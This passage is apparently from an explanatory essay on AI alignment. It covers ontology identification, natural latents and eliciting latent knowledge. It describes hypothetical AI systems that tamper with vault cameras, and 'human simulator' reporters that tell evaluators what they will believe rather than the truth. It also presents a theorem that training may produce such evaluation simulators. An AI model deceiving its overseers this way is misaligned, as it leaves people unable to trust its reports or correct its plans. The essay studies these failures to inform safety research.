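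In the strictest form of restriction, people endorse every concept in the model and write the goal themselves, so the goal is not in doubt.

Then an experiment reveals nuclear and quantum effects. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would keep making diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't draw this conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest explanation available to it is that the universe is made of classical atoms, some of which form an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam.

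On this hypothesis, the diamonds around us are only data inside a simulation and contain no type-6 objects, so they don't count. The agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. Nobody can say what that would look like, but there is no reason to expect it to involve making real diamonds.

Freeing the predictor doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose the agent may also believe in quantum universes, but its goal still counts only classical atoms, so every quantum universe gets the same score c. If the atomic universes have a combined probability p, the expected score of an action is

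p × (expected diamond in the atomic universes) + (1 − p) × c.

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses entirely by what would happen in the atomic universes, even if it considers them a billion times less likely than the others. It behaves like AIXI-atomic even though it understands quantum physics. The free predictor helps only if someone also supplies φ.

This example is the strongest objection to restriction because the usual measurements would not detect the problem. When a list of bird attributes omits something useful, the model makes more mistakes, and its builders can see the gap. AIXI-atomic's giant computer can reproduce any quantum experiment, so the agent may still predict its webcam very well. The false ontology has changed what the agent is trying to achieve, but neither its accuracy nor the text of its goal would show this.

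If a medical system's goal were to keep patients' knees at a low Kellgren–Lawrence grade, treating pain that the grade misses would not count toward that goal, however well the system predicted the pain.

The atomic agent is unrealistic because its designers gave every non-atomic universe a probability of exactly zero, and because it has enough computing power to seriously consider a universe-sized computer as an explanation. A real learner restricted to a false ontology would more likely predict badly, and its builders would notice.

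However, the problem could also arise in more ordinary ways. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, the agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, and any such change could break the link between the goal and the model. When the Arbital page was written, nobody had proposed a theory of how to reason with models that have several levels, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

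Updating the goal can also force a choice about values. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Scientists can describe a chimpanzee's brain and abilities, but people still have to decide how much those abilities matter. The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but if its definition of a programmer also relied on classical atoms, it would first have to work out who the programmers are.

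### Hypotheses that people can search

Arbital suggests a "transparent prior" as a remedy. The agent may consider explanations for any observations, but it has to build them from parts that people know how to search. This restricts the form of the model while leaving its content open.

For example, the agent's hypotheses could be networks of causes and effects. A goal could then refer to whatever causes a picture of a diamond, a phrase that would have no clear meaning if the hypotheses were arbitrary computer programs. A richer language might also include objects and categories. The hope is that the best explanation of the world in that language would already contain a category for diamond, perhaps as one of hundreds of thousands.

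The programmers would still have to find that category. They could search for something that fits a description, such as a material whose units each bond to four similar units in a tetrahedral pattern. They could look for the common cause of many labelled pictures of diamonds, or inspect the model by hand. A search program has the advantage that they can rerun it whenever the model changes. If it finds several candidates, Arbital recommends asking the programmers which one they meant instead of pursuing a mixture.

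The proposal can fail in the same way as AIXI-atomic. If the language has no natural way to describe the real world, the best hypothesis may be a network of causes that simulates some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* studies the search on a small scale, using a grid of cells that change by simple rules. One pattern, the glider, reappears every four steps, slightly further along, so a person watching the grid sees an object moving across it. The rules are defined only in terms of cells, just as quantum field theory has no term for strawberries. The task is to find the glider in a model that describes only the cells. The Center expects the same ideas to apply to messier AI systems.

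A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the remedy addresses a real difficulty. The commenter argues that the trouble comes from specifying the goal directly, by writing down a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it, and that nobody expects to specify complicated human values that way. An agent that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method again after its understanding of physics changed, or its understanding of the word might adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter later added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised a similar objection. The commenter thinks the diamond example is simple enough to tempt people into a strategy that would fail anyway.

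This is a good objection to hand-written definitions. Today's language models can discuss diamonds in terms of jewellery, chemistry or quantum mechanics, although nobody gave them a table of atoms. But a model can use a word without having a goal about the thing it refers to. A learned goal also has to come from examples, and the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from examples that were all correct. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but considers ontology identification a strange way to describe it.

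Others object to the choice of goal. In a discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, one participant calls diamond maximization a seriously mistaken subproblem, because an agent that optimises a single quantity is probably unnatural and extremely hard to build. That may be true, but the hospital's system also needs something in its model that corresponds to sight, even if it has many other goals and maximises none of them.

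### When a translation must exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent can be sure that its concept can be worked out from another agent's, whatever the other's concepts are like. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between those parts with a latent (Λ_A for Alice, Λ_B for Bob), a variable that they infer and don't observe directly.

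A natural latent is one that meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once the latent is known, learning about one part gives no further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to work out the latent: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

When both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

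Suppose a bag contains two coins. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Someone draws a coin and flips it 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the afternoon. Alice's latent is which coin was drawn. Given the coin, the morning's results give no further information about the afternoon's, so mediation holds. Either set of flips alone identifies the coin with near certainty, so redundancy very nearly holds too.

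Bob has never thought about which coin it was. He records only the number of heads from the morning. That number also satisfies mediation, because it contains all the information the morning's flips give about the afternoon's. If he recorded 88 heads, anyone can work out that Alice's latent is "the coin that favours heads".

Now suppose there is only one flip in the morning and one in the afternoon. Bob can use the morning flip as his latent, but it will indicate the wrong coin 10 per cent of the time, so redundancy fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

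The proof follows the same reasoning. Bob's latent must contain everything X₁ and X₂ share, or it wouldn't account for the whole connection between them. If Alice can read her latent from either part alone, the parts share it, so Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can read it from either part alone.

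The result holds approximately when its conditions do. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and Alice wants to know which side came up more often in 1,000 flips. Seeing another 1,000 flips of the same coin leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. Someone who knows the coin's exact bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her answer.

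Temperature is another of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable portion has the same temperature as the rest, and apart from this shared temperature, distant portions are nearly independent. So de Blanc's thermostat agent may be better off than it seemed. Its definition of temperature used atoms, but the concept should still apply under a new theory as long as that theory makes the same predictions about those portions.

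A person's sex may be close to a natural latent between a retinal photograph and a chromosome test. A network that identifies sex from the photograph with 97 per cent accuracy leaves at most 0.19 bits of uncertainty, out of 1 bit. Ophthalmologists could not see the difference, but that doesn't affect redundancy, which depends on what the photograph contains. But the general bound allows up to 0.39 bits of uncertainty in the translation, which is a weak guarantee for a yes-or-no concept.

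Health is a less promising case because no single part of the body is enough to tell whether a patient is healthy. A patient can have perfect eyes and a failing heart. People might be able to divide "healthy" into narrower concepts that satisfy redundancy, but many of the things they care about may be like health, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for those.

Alice and Bob must also make matching predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. The usual reason for leaving a machine unrestricted is that it predicts better than people do. A builder would therefore have to find parts of the world where people already predict as well as the machine, and those may not be the parts that matter most.

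Even when the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, it doesn't provide one. If Bob's latent is the raw photograph, then "Alice's concept is a function of Bob's" means only that someone could in principle compute her concept from the photograph. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Whether people and machines arrive at the same concepts

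A translation would be easier to find if capable learners tended to form the same concepts as people. Wentworth and Lorell think they largely do. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the work of narrowing down its possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers have found many apparently human concepts inside neural networks and can merge parts of separately trained networks. A 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

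Wentworth and Lorell also give a theoretical reason to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between two parts of the world, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be read from either part alone, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

Much of this evidence comes from networks that learned from human writing and from photographs people chose to take. These networks could have picked up human concepts from that data, so a system that learned in another way might not develop them. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games. It developed many human chess concepts, but also some that grandmasters had to be taught.

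Human concepts and learned features overlap only partly in other systems too. Go programs lack the human concept of a ring of stones, and robust image classifiers don't always separate categories where people do.

Agreement on everyday concepts may also be weak evidence of agreement in the cases where a goal is hardest to translate. Classical physics works well for ordinary objects, and quantum physics reproduces its predictions there, but quantum physics isn't just a more detailed version of classical physics. Two learners could agree about every diamond in a jeweller's shop and still describe matter in ways that don't correspond.

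### Extending a concept to unfamiliar cases

If the concepts overlap well enough, a builder might hope to find them automatically. People would label cases they understand, and a program would search the predictor's internal activity for a computation that gives the same answers. The alignment researcher Alex Flint and others have argued that no such method can both generalise and be guaranteed safe, because doing both would require knowledge of what people value.

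Suppose the question is whether a diamond is still in a vault. Flint assumes a method that never returns "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly returns "yes" in at least one case beyond those that people can label. The builder can then add that case to the labelled set, train a new predictor on different data if necessary, and run the method again. Because every "yes" is reliable, the labelled set stays reliable as it grows. If each round succeeds, the process can extend the concept far beyond anything people understand.

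But the right way to extend a concept depends on what people want it for. The organisers of a paragliding event had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have adjusted their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes.

Another example is a robot surgeon that could turn a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog's organs would all be healthy, but it would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Moving or rotating either one does no harm, so a method would have to distinguish mirroring from these other changes for dogs but not for diamonds. The labels contained only plain answers to factual questions, so Flint asks where the information about human values came from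 if the method gets such cases right.

Flint argues that a method that tried to avoid the difficulty by refusing to answer in strange situations would still need knowledge of human values, because it would have to recognise which situations are strange in a way that matters to people. He and his colleagues present the argument as a step towards an impossibility proof, which they have not completed. Such a proof would not rule out people studying a network piece by piece and identifying their concepts in it themselves.

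Critics have focused on the repetition. Running a method again adds no information beyond the original labels, the predictors' data and the method's own assumptions. If those are enough to settle the distant cases, it is unsurprising that the process reaches them, and otherwise some round will fail. Assuming that every round can succeed is therefore close to assuming the argument's surprising conclusion.

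A program can also improve forever without becoming much more capable. One critic imagines a program that can tell whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, but only if the essay is short and simple. An improved version deletes a blank space from the end of the essay and tries again. Each round of improvement adds a few essays that were slightly too long before, but the program only ever learns to ignore trailing spaces.

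Small errors also weaken the guarantee. If each new answer has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, 1,000 new answers have only a 37 per cent chance of all being correct. One critic suggests that the paradox would disappear if the method became less confident as it moved away from the labelled cases.

Another reply is that a goal doesn't need an answer for every case. If the diamond has been taken apart and reassembled, the system can report that the question is ambiguous. A planner that requires a clear "yes" can then choose one of the many plans that leave the diamond plainly in the vault. Similarly, if every licensed pilot in the labelled cases was also experienced, a system could detect this and give no verdict on a pilot who had a license or experience but not both.

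This makes the task much easier, because the system only has to recognise doubtful cases, not resolve them. It works less well when a case doesn't look doubtful to anyone. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have labelled the dog healthy after the operation, and even if they had examined its body after it starved, they would have found normal organs.

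## Asking an unrestricted learner to report what it knows

A builder who can't find a human concept inside a learner can instead let the learner keep its own concepts and train it to answer questions about the human one. A doctor considering a treatment plan that nobody fully understands could ask the diabetes system, "Will this patient keep her sight?" and reject the plan if the answer is no. This helps only if the answer reflects what the system has predicted about her eyes rather than what the doctor is likely to believe.

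### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to illustrate the problem. The building protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The AI that runs it contains a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. People judge which forecasts look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search program picks the actions whose forecast that model rates highest.

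People can judge a forecast without understanding the actions behind it, so the system can use plans too complicated for them to follow. But a plan that stops a thief and a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera lead to the same video. Extra cameras would catch some tampering, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them because a capable system could search for ways to fool each new sensor too.

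The predictor probably contains the missing information. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, some part of its computation must track the tampering. In this sense the predictor has latent knowledge of the tampering, meaning knowledge that the video doesn't reveal. The proposal is to attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, people can reject the plan without finding out how the theft works.

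The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can spot any tampering, and they reward the reporter for correct answers. They then hope the reporter will also answer correctly when the plans are too complicated for them to check.

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human trainers each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two very different reporters then fit the training data:

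- **The direct translator** works out the human variables from the predictor's variables. It finds the points occupied by diamond and reports which human location they belong to.
- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the forecast video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In the easy cases, people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. If the tampering is undetectable, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If training produces the human simulator, the search program could pick plans that fool people, just as it could without a reporter.

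Trainers' mistakes favour the human simulator, which copies them and so scores better than the direct translator. If training takes 10,000 examples, even one systematic mistake in 10,000 could matter. Christiano and colleagues think trainers could reduce such errors, for example by penalising only clearly wrong answers and using an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. They therefore assume perfect labels for most of their analysis, but the two reporters still fit the labels equally well.

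### Which questions the reporter has to answer

The direct translator does the same job as φ in the previous section, and unfamiliar cases such as the mirror-image dog could cause the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues avoid most of it by asking only for what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter must answer plain questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. It doesn't have to settle borderline cases or teach people new concepts.

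Christiano and colleagues also consider a case where the human concept is mistaken. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the predictor's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people explain by miasma. If someone had poisoned all ten, the reporter should answer that miasma was not the cause. They would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure, since the concept is too vague.

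A learner restricted to the concept of miasma would predict epidemics badly, whereas an unrestricted learner can use the concept of viruses. But people who ask it only about miasma won't learn that viruses exist. Leaving the learner unrestricted therefore keeps human mistakes from making it less accurate, without correcting them.

Narrow answers may still be enough for safety. If an AI can keep people alive, healthy and free to think, those people can leave harder questions for later, when they are wiser. The reporter would have to distinguish a healthy person on camera from an actor or a recording, but it wouldn't need to explain every technology that could produce the deception.

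### Why not restrict the predictor?

Christiano and colleagues recognise that people could avoid the problem by not building predictors they can't understand. They set this option aside because they want a solution for the worst case, in which incomprehensible models are extremely useful and somebody will have a strong incentive to build them. A safe method that performs much worse wouldn't remove that incentive.

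They therefore require a solution to be competitive. The system with a reporter must have the same inputs and outputs as the original, apart from its answers to questions. Its training error, running time and training computation must also be similar to the original's.

This requirement rules out some ways of closing the gap between human and machine concepts. People could use AI assistants to study the world until they understood everything the predictor does. But the assistants might need far more computation than the predictor, because finding a pattern that predicts well can be much easier than finding an explanation that people can follow. For example, a program that predicts how a protein folds could take much less computation to train than one that also explains why it folds that way.

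In an online discussion of the report, one participant suggested rewarding the predictor for having internal parts that people can easily interpret. The reply was that the best predictor might be incomprehensible, in which case a team that didn't reward interpretability would get better predictions. The participant then asked why pushing a predictor towards human concepts should be worse than pushing a reporter away from a simple human simulator, since both take effort. The answer was that if training a reporter takes 10 per cent as much effort as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's share raises the total by only about 9 per cent, whereas changing the predictor could weaken everything the system does.

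According to another reply in that discussion, someone willing to give up a lot of performance has a simple alternative. They can train the model to predict what people would predict, rather than reality, with whatever AI help those people can safely use. Such a model couldn't use knowledge that those people lack.

This argument against restriction depends on an unrestricted learner predicting much better than one restricted to human concepts. The gap was negligible for the knee grades and large for some lists of bird attributes, and nobody has measured it for the very capable systems that Christiano and colleagues have in mind. A hospital whose restricted model predicts almost as well as an unrestricted one has little reason to accept an opaque model and a reporter it can't check.

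### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues test proposals through a game. A "builder" suggests a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. This world can be very unlikely, so a counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for new proposals in the game. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describes severe mismatches between the two ontologies as one of the conditions that make the problem especially hard. The center received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. Of these, 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 each, and another 24 received $1,000 each. A proposal could win by handling all the counterexamples published so far, so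 a prize didn't mean that it had solved the problem.

A preference for simple reporters can select a human simulator over a direct translator, which is the honest reporter. The translator can be simpler, because it needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the whole world. But the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, and the simulator does not. In the Game of Life, for example, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object people recognise, while the simulator stores only how the objects behave. If the objects contain enough cells, the translator is more complicated than the simulator.

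Other proposals limit what the reporter may read. A human simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, while a direct translator, the honest reporter, can use earlier results. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but the human simulator also needs the later result showing whether the screen rips. Penalising reporters for using late results should therefore favour the direct translator.

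The breaker replies with a case in which a more careful thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. The dishonest answer is therefore available earlier than the honest one.

Several prize entrants suggested letting the reporter read only a small, fixed part of the predictor for each question. This fails if facts have no fixed place. A predictor might keep a growing list of statements about the world and store "the diamond is gone" in the next free space. The reporter then has to search for the fact, and if it can do that, it can also search for whatever determines what people will believe.

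These proposals also restrict the learner's features, but only in the reporter, leaving the predictor unrestricted. Their counterexamples show that hiding the visible evidence from the reporter may not make it honest, because other parts of the predictor may reveal what people will conclude from that evidence.

Trainers could also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose some plans read the same memory location repeatedly. People can notice this, but only the predictor's model includes how the repeated reads help to corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent and the chance of defending the diamond at 1 per cent, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the forecasts. A person who sees the diamond looking safe considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely.

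Averaged over these plans, the human simulator therefore gives tampering and a successful defence a probability of 25 per cent each, but gives almost no probability to both happening together. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator gives tampering 49 per cent and a successful defence 1 per cent, with both together at about 0.5 per cent, as expected if they are independent. A strong tendency for one explanation to exclude the other is thus a sign of a human simulator, and trainers could penalise it.

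A dishonest reporter could work out which correlations the trainers will check and adjust its answers to match. This takes effort, but possibly less than translating from an enormous predictor, because the effort may depend mainly on how complicated human thinking is. Christiano and colleagues call this counterargument of theirs far from watertight, and think some consistency check might give honest reporters a real advantage.

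Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be made continuous, so that small changes in the world change its answers only slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, a screen showing a fake picture might go up in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and the video no longer shows it going up. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's barely changes. But trainers would have to use changes in the predictor's state to measure changes in the world, and a small change in one may be a large change in the other. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what that state represents.

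Other entrants proposed training reporters for a series of increasingly capable predictors. With a very simple predictor, the honest reporter may also be the simplest. Each new reporter then needs only a small adjustment, and staying honest could take less change than becoming a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope to keep systems honest as they train.

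The counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of predicting, which has little influence at first and gradually takes over. The honest reporter needs a new translation as soon as the new method appears, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier than learning that translation. The reporter could then be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and dishonest about the rest. It would pass many tests, and it would first be dishonest about the least familiar concepts.

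If they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter would then have to detect the tampering. The argument fails if training also rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem and proved that a large class of training methods can't guarantee an honest reporter. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added variables for the agent's decisions and the score it receives.

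In the simplest example, a weather agent receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to answer a question. Sunshine affects the readings, but neither the agent nor its developers observe it directly. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the readings but none from sunshine to the score, because the developers can't reward an answer based on a fact they don't know.

They define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every possible change in conditions. An agent is robustly capable if its policy for each change earns the highest expected score under that change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers score the answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

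They separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable:

P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes) for every other value y′.

Here P_A is the probability in the agent's model. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if the agent's observations are enough to determine the answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct, so its honest answers are also truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honest ones, as long as somebody can tell which answers are true.

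The trouble comes from questions that the developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that judges whether code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. In the simplified version below, only the first two kinds of code appear in training.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
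| Obviously faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Faulty in a way the engineer would miss | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

An evaluation simulator answers with whatever the evaluator will conclude. It is the same as a human simulator, except that the evaluator may be a machine.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then under some conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns a higher score. Random mistakes don't have this effect, since the agent can't predict them.

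The impossibility theorem covers the more hopeful case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. It assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that does perfectly in training. Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof has five steps.

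1. Define two ways of scoring answers. One gives a point for the answer most likely to be true, given what the agent observes. The other gives a point for matching the evaluator's verdict.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes under any training condition, so the same answers earn the most points either way.
3. Take an agent that maximises agreement with the evaluator under every condition, including those outside training. By step 2, it is also a perfect truth-teller in training.
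4. The training method is indifferent between agents that do perfectly in training, so it may produce this one.
5. By assumption, the evaluator is wrong under some condition outside training. There the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although its own model makes another answer more probable.

This is goal misgeneralization in question answering. Being honest corresponds to reaching the coin in CoinRun, and agreeing with the evaluator corresponds to reaching the end of the level. As in CoinRun, neither more examples of the same kind nor perfect feedback can help. The two agents could be distinguished only under conditions where the evaluator knows the truth and the simulated verdict would be wrong, and the theorem still applies as long as the evaluator errs under some remaining conditions.

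Economists know how to make people reveal private information. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, your best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. But this works only if the auctioneer hands over the item each time. Friedl and colleagues point out that a trained system must keep answering honestly after training, when no reward depends on its answers.

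The theorem proves that an evaluation simulator is possible, but doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one. Real training methods are biased towards simplicity, so they are not indifferent between honest agents and simulators. If developers could show that their method favours honest agents, the theorem would no longer apply to it. The penalties for complexity, late results and inconsistency are all meant to create that preference, but the counterexamples describe cases where they would favour simulators instead.

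### Shared concepts and access to the internals

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They set aside mismatched ontologies, and note that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question.

Because of this assumption, the theorem also counts against one of the main hopes for restriction. A learner that used only human concepts could still be an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator's approval is itself a human concept. Even where natural latents guarantee that a human concept has a counterpart in the learner's model, the learner may not report that counterpart's value. Shared concepts make honest answers easier to define and check, but the builder still needs a way to get the learner to give them.

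Friedl and colleagues describe the methods the theorem covers as depending only on the agent's behaviour, so the theorem does not rule out a restriction on the learner's internals. A method that inspects the agent's computation, and rejects agents that get their answers by modelling the evaluator, might favour the honest agent over the simulator. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine how a network computes its answers, to provide feedback during training. Nobody has proved that such a method would produce an honest agent.

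How well inspection works depends on how the predictor stores what it knows. In the easy case that Christiano and colleagues consider, a single unit is active whenever the diamond is in the room. Researchers could read that unit's value directly, though they would have to check that it doesn't track whether people think the diamond is in the room. In the hard case, a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's whole state. Researchers who search through enough complicated functions can find one that gives sensible answers in every case they check, but it may be a human simulator that they have built themselves.

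A concept bottleneck avoids this search because its builders decide in advance which unit will represent each concept. But they still need human labels to check that each unit represents the concept it's named after, and people can't supply those labels for the questions in the diamond example.

### Reading answers from language models

Some experiments have tested whether a model's internal activity reveals an answer that its output does not give. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, in *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models*, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and tested them on prompts where the model's answers were wrong.

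The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, as measured by how well each method's scores separated true statements from false ones. On questions harder than those used to train it, the probe recovered 75 per cent. The second figure is more relevant to the diamond problem, which requires a method that people set up on easy cases to work on harder ones.

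These models had learned both the right answer and a rule for giving a wrong one, and a simple classifier could usually find the right answer in their internal activity. That is encouraging for systems that store facts this accessibly. But the researchers could check every answer, and people already knew how to state the facts. The experiment didn't test a predictor whose concepts have no human names, or a fact that people can express but only a machine can establish. Researchers could get closer to that case with AlphaZero's chess concepts by asking a reporter plain questions about positions that the best players misjudge, then checking the answers by playing out the positions.

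### Honesty by design

Another approach is to build a system with no incentive to please anyone. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain what it observes instead of acting in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Because the system wouldn't pursue goals of its own, they hope it would be trustworthy enough to help with research and check other AIs' plans.

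Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like this one. They call anything that gives answers under varying conditions an "agent", so the proof doesn't require the system to want anything or to plan. A system with no aims in the world could still learn to report what the evaluator would accept instead of what is true, if its training rewarded both equally.

Whether the theorem defeats the proposal therefore depends on how developers train the part that answers questions. If they rewarded it for answers that an evaluator approved, and knew nothing more about which answers the training favoured, they would have no guarantee of honesty. A design that built answers directly from the system's theories might favour honesty, but developers would have to show that "the diamond is safe" in those theories refers to the diamond and not to what people say about it.
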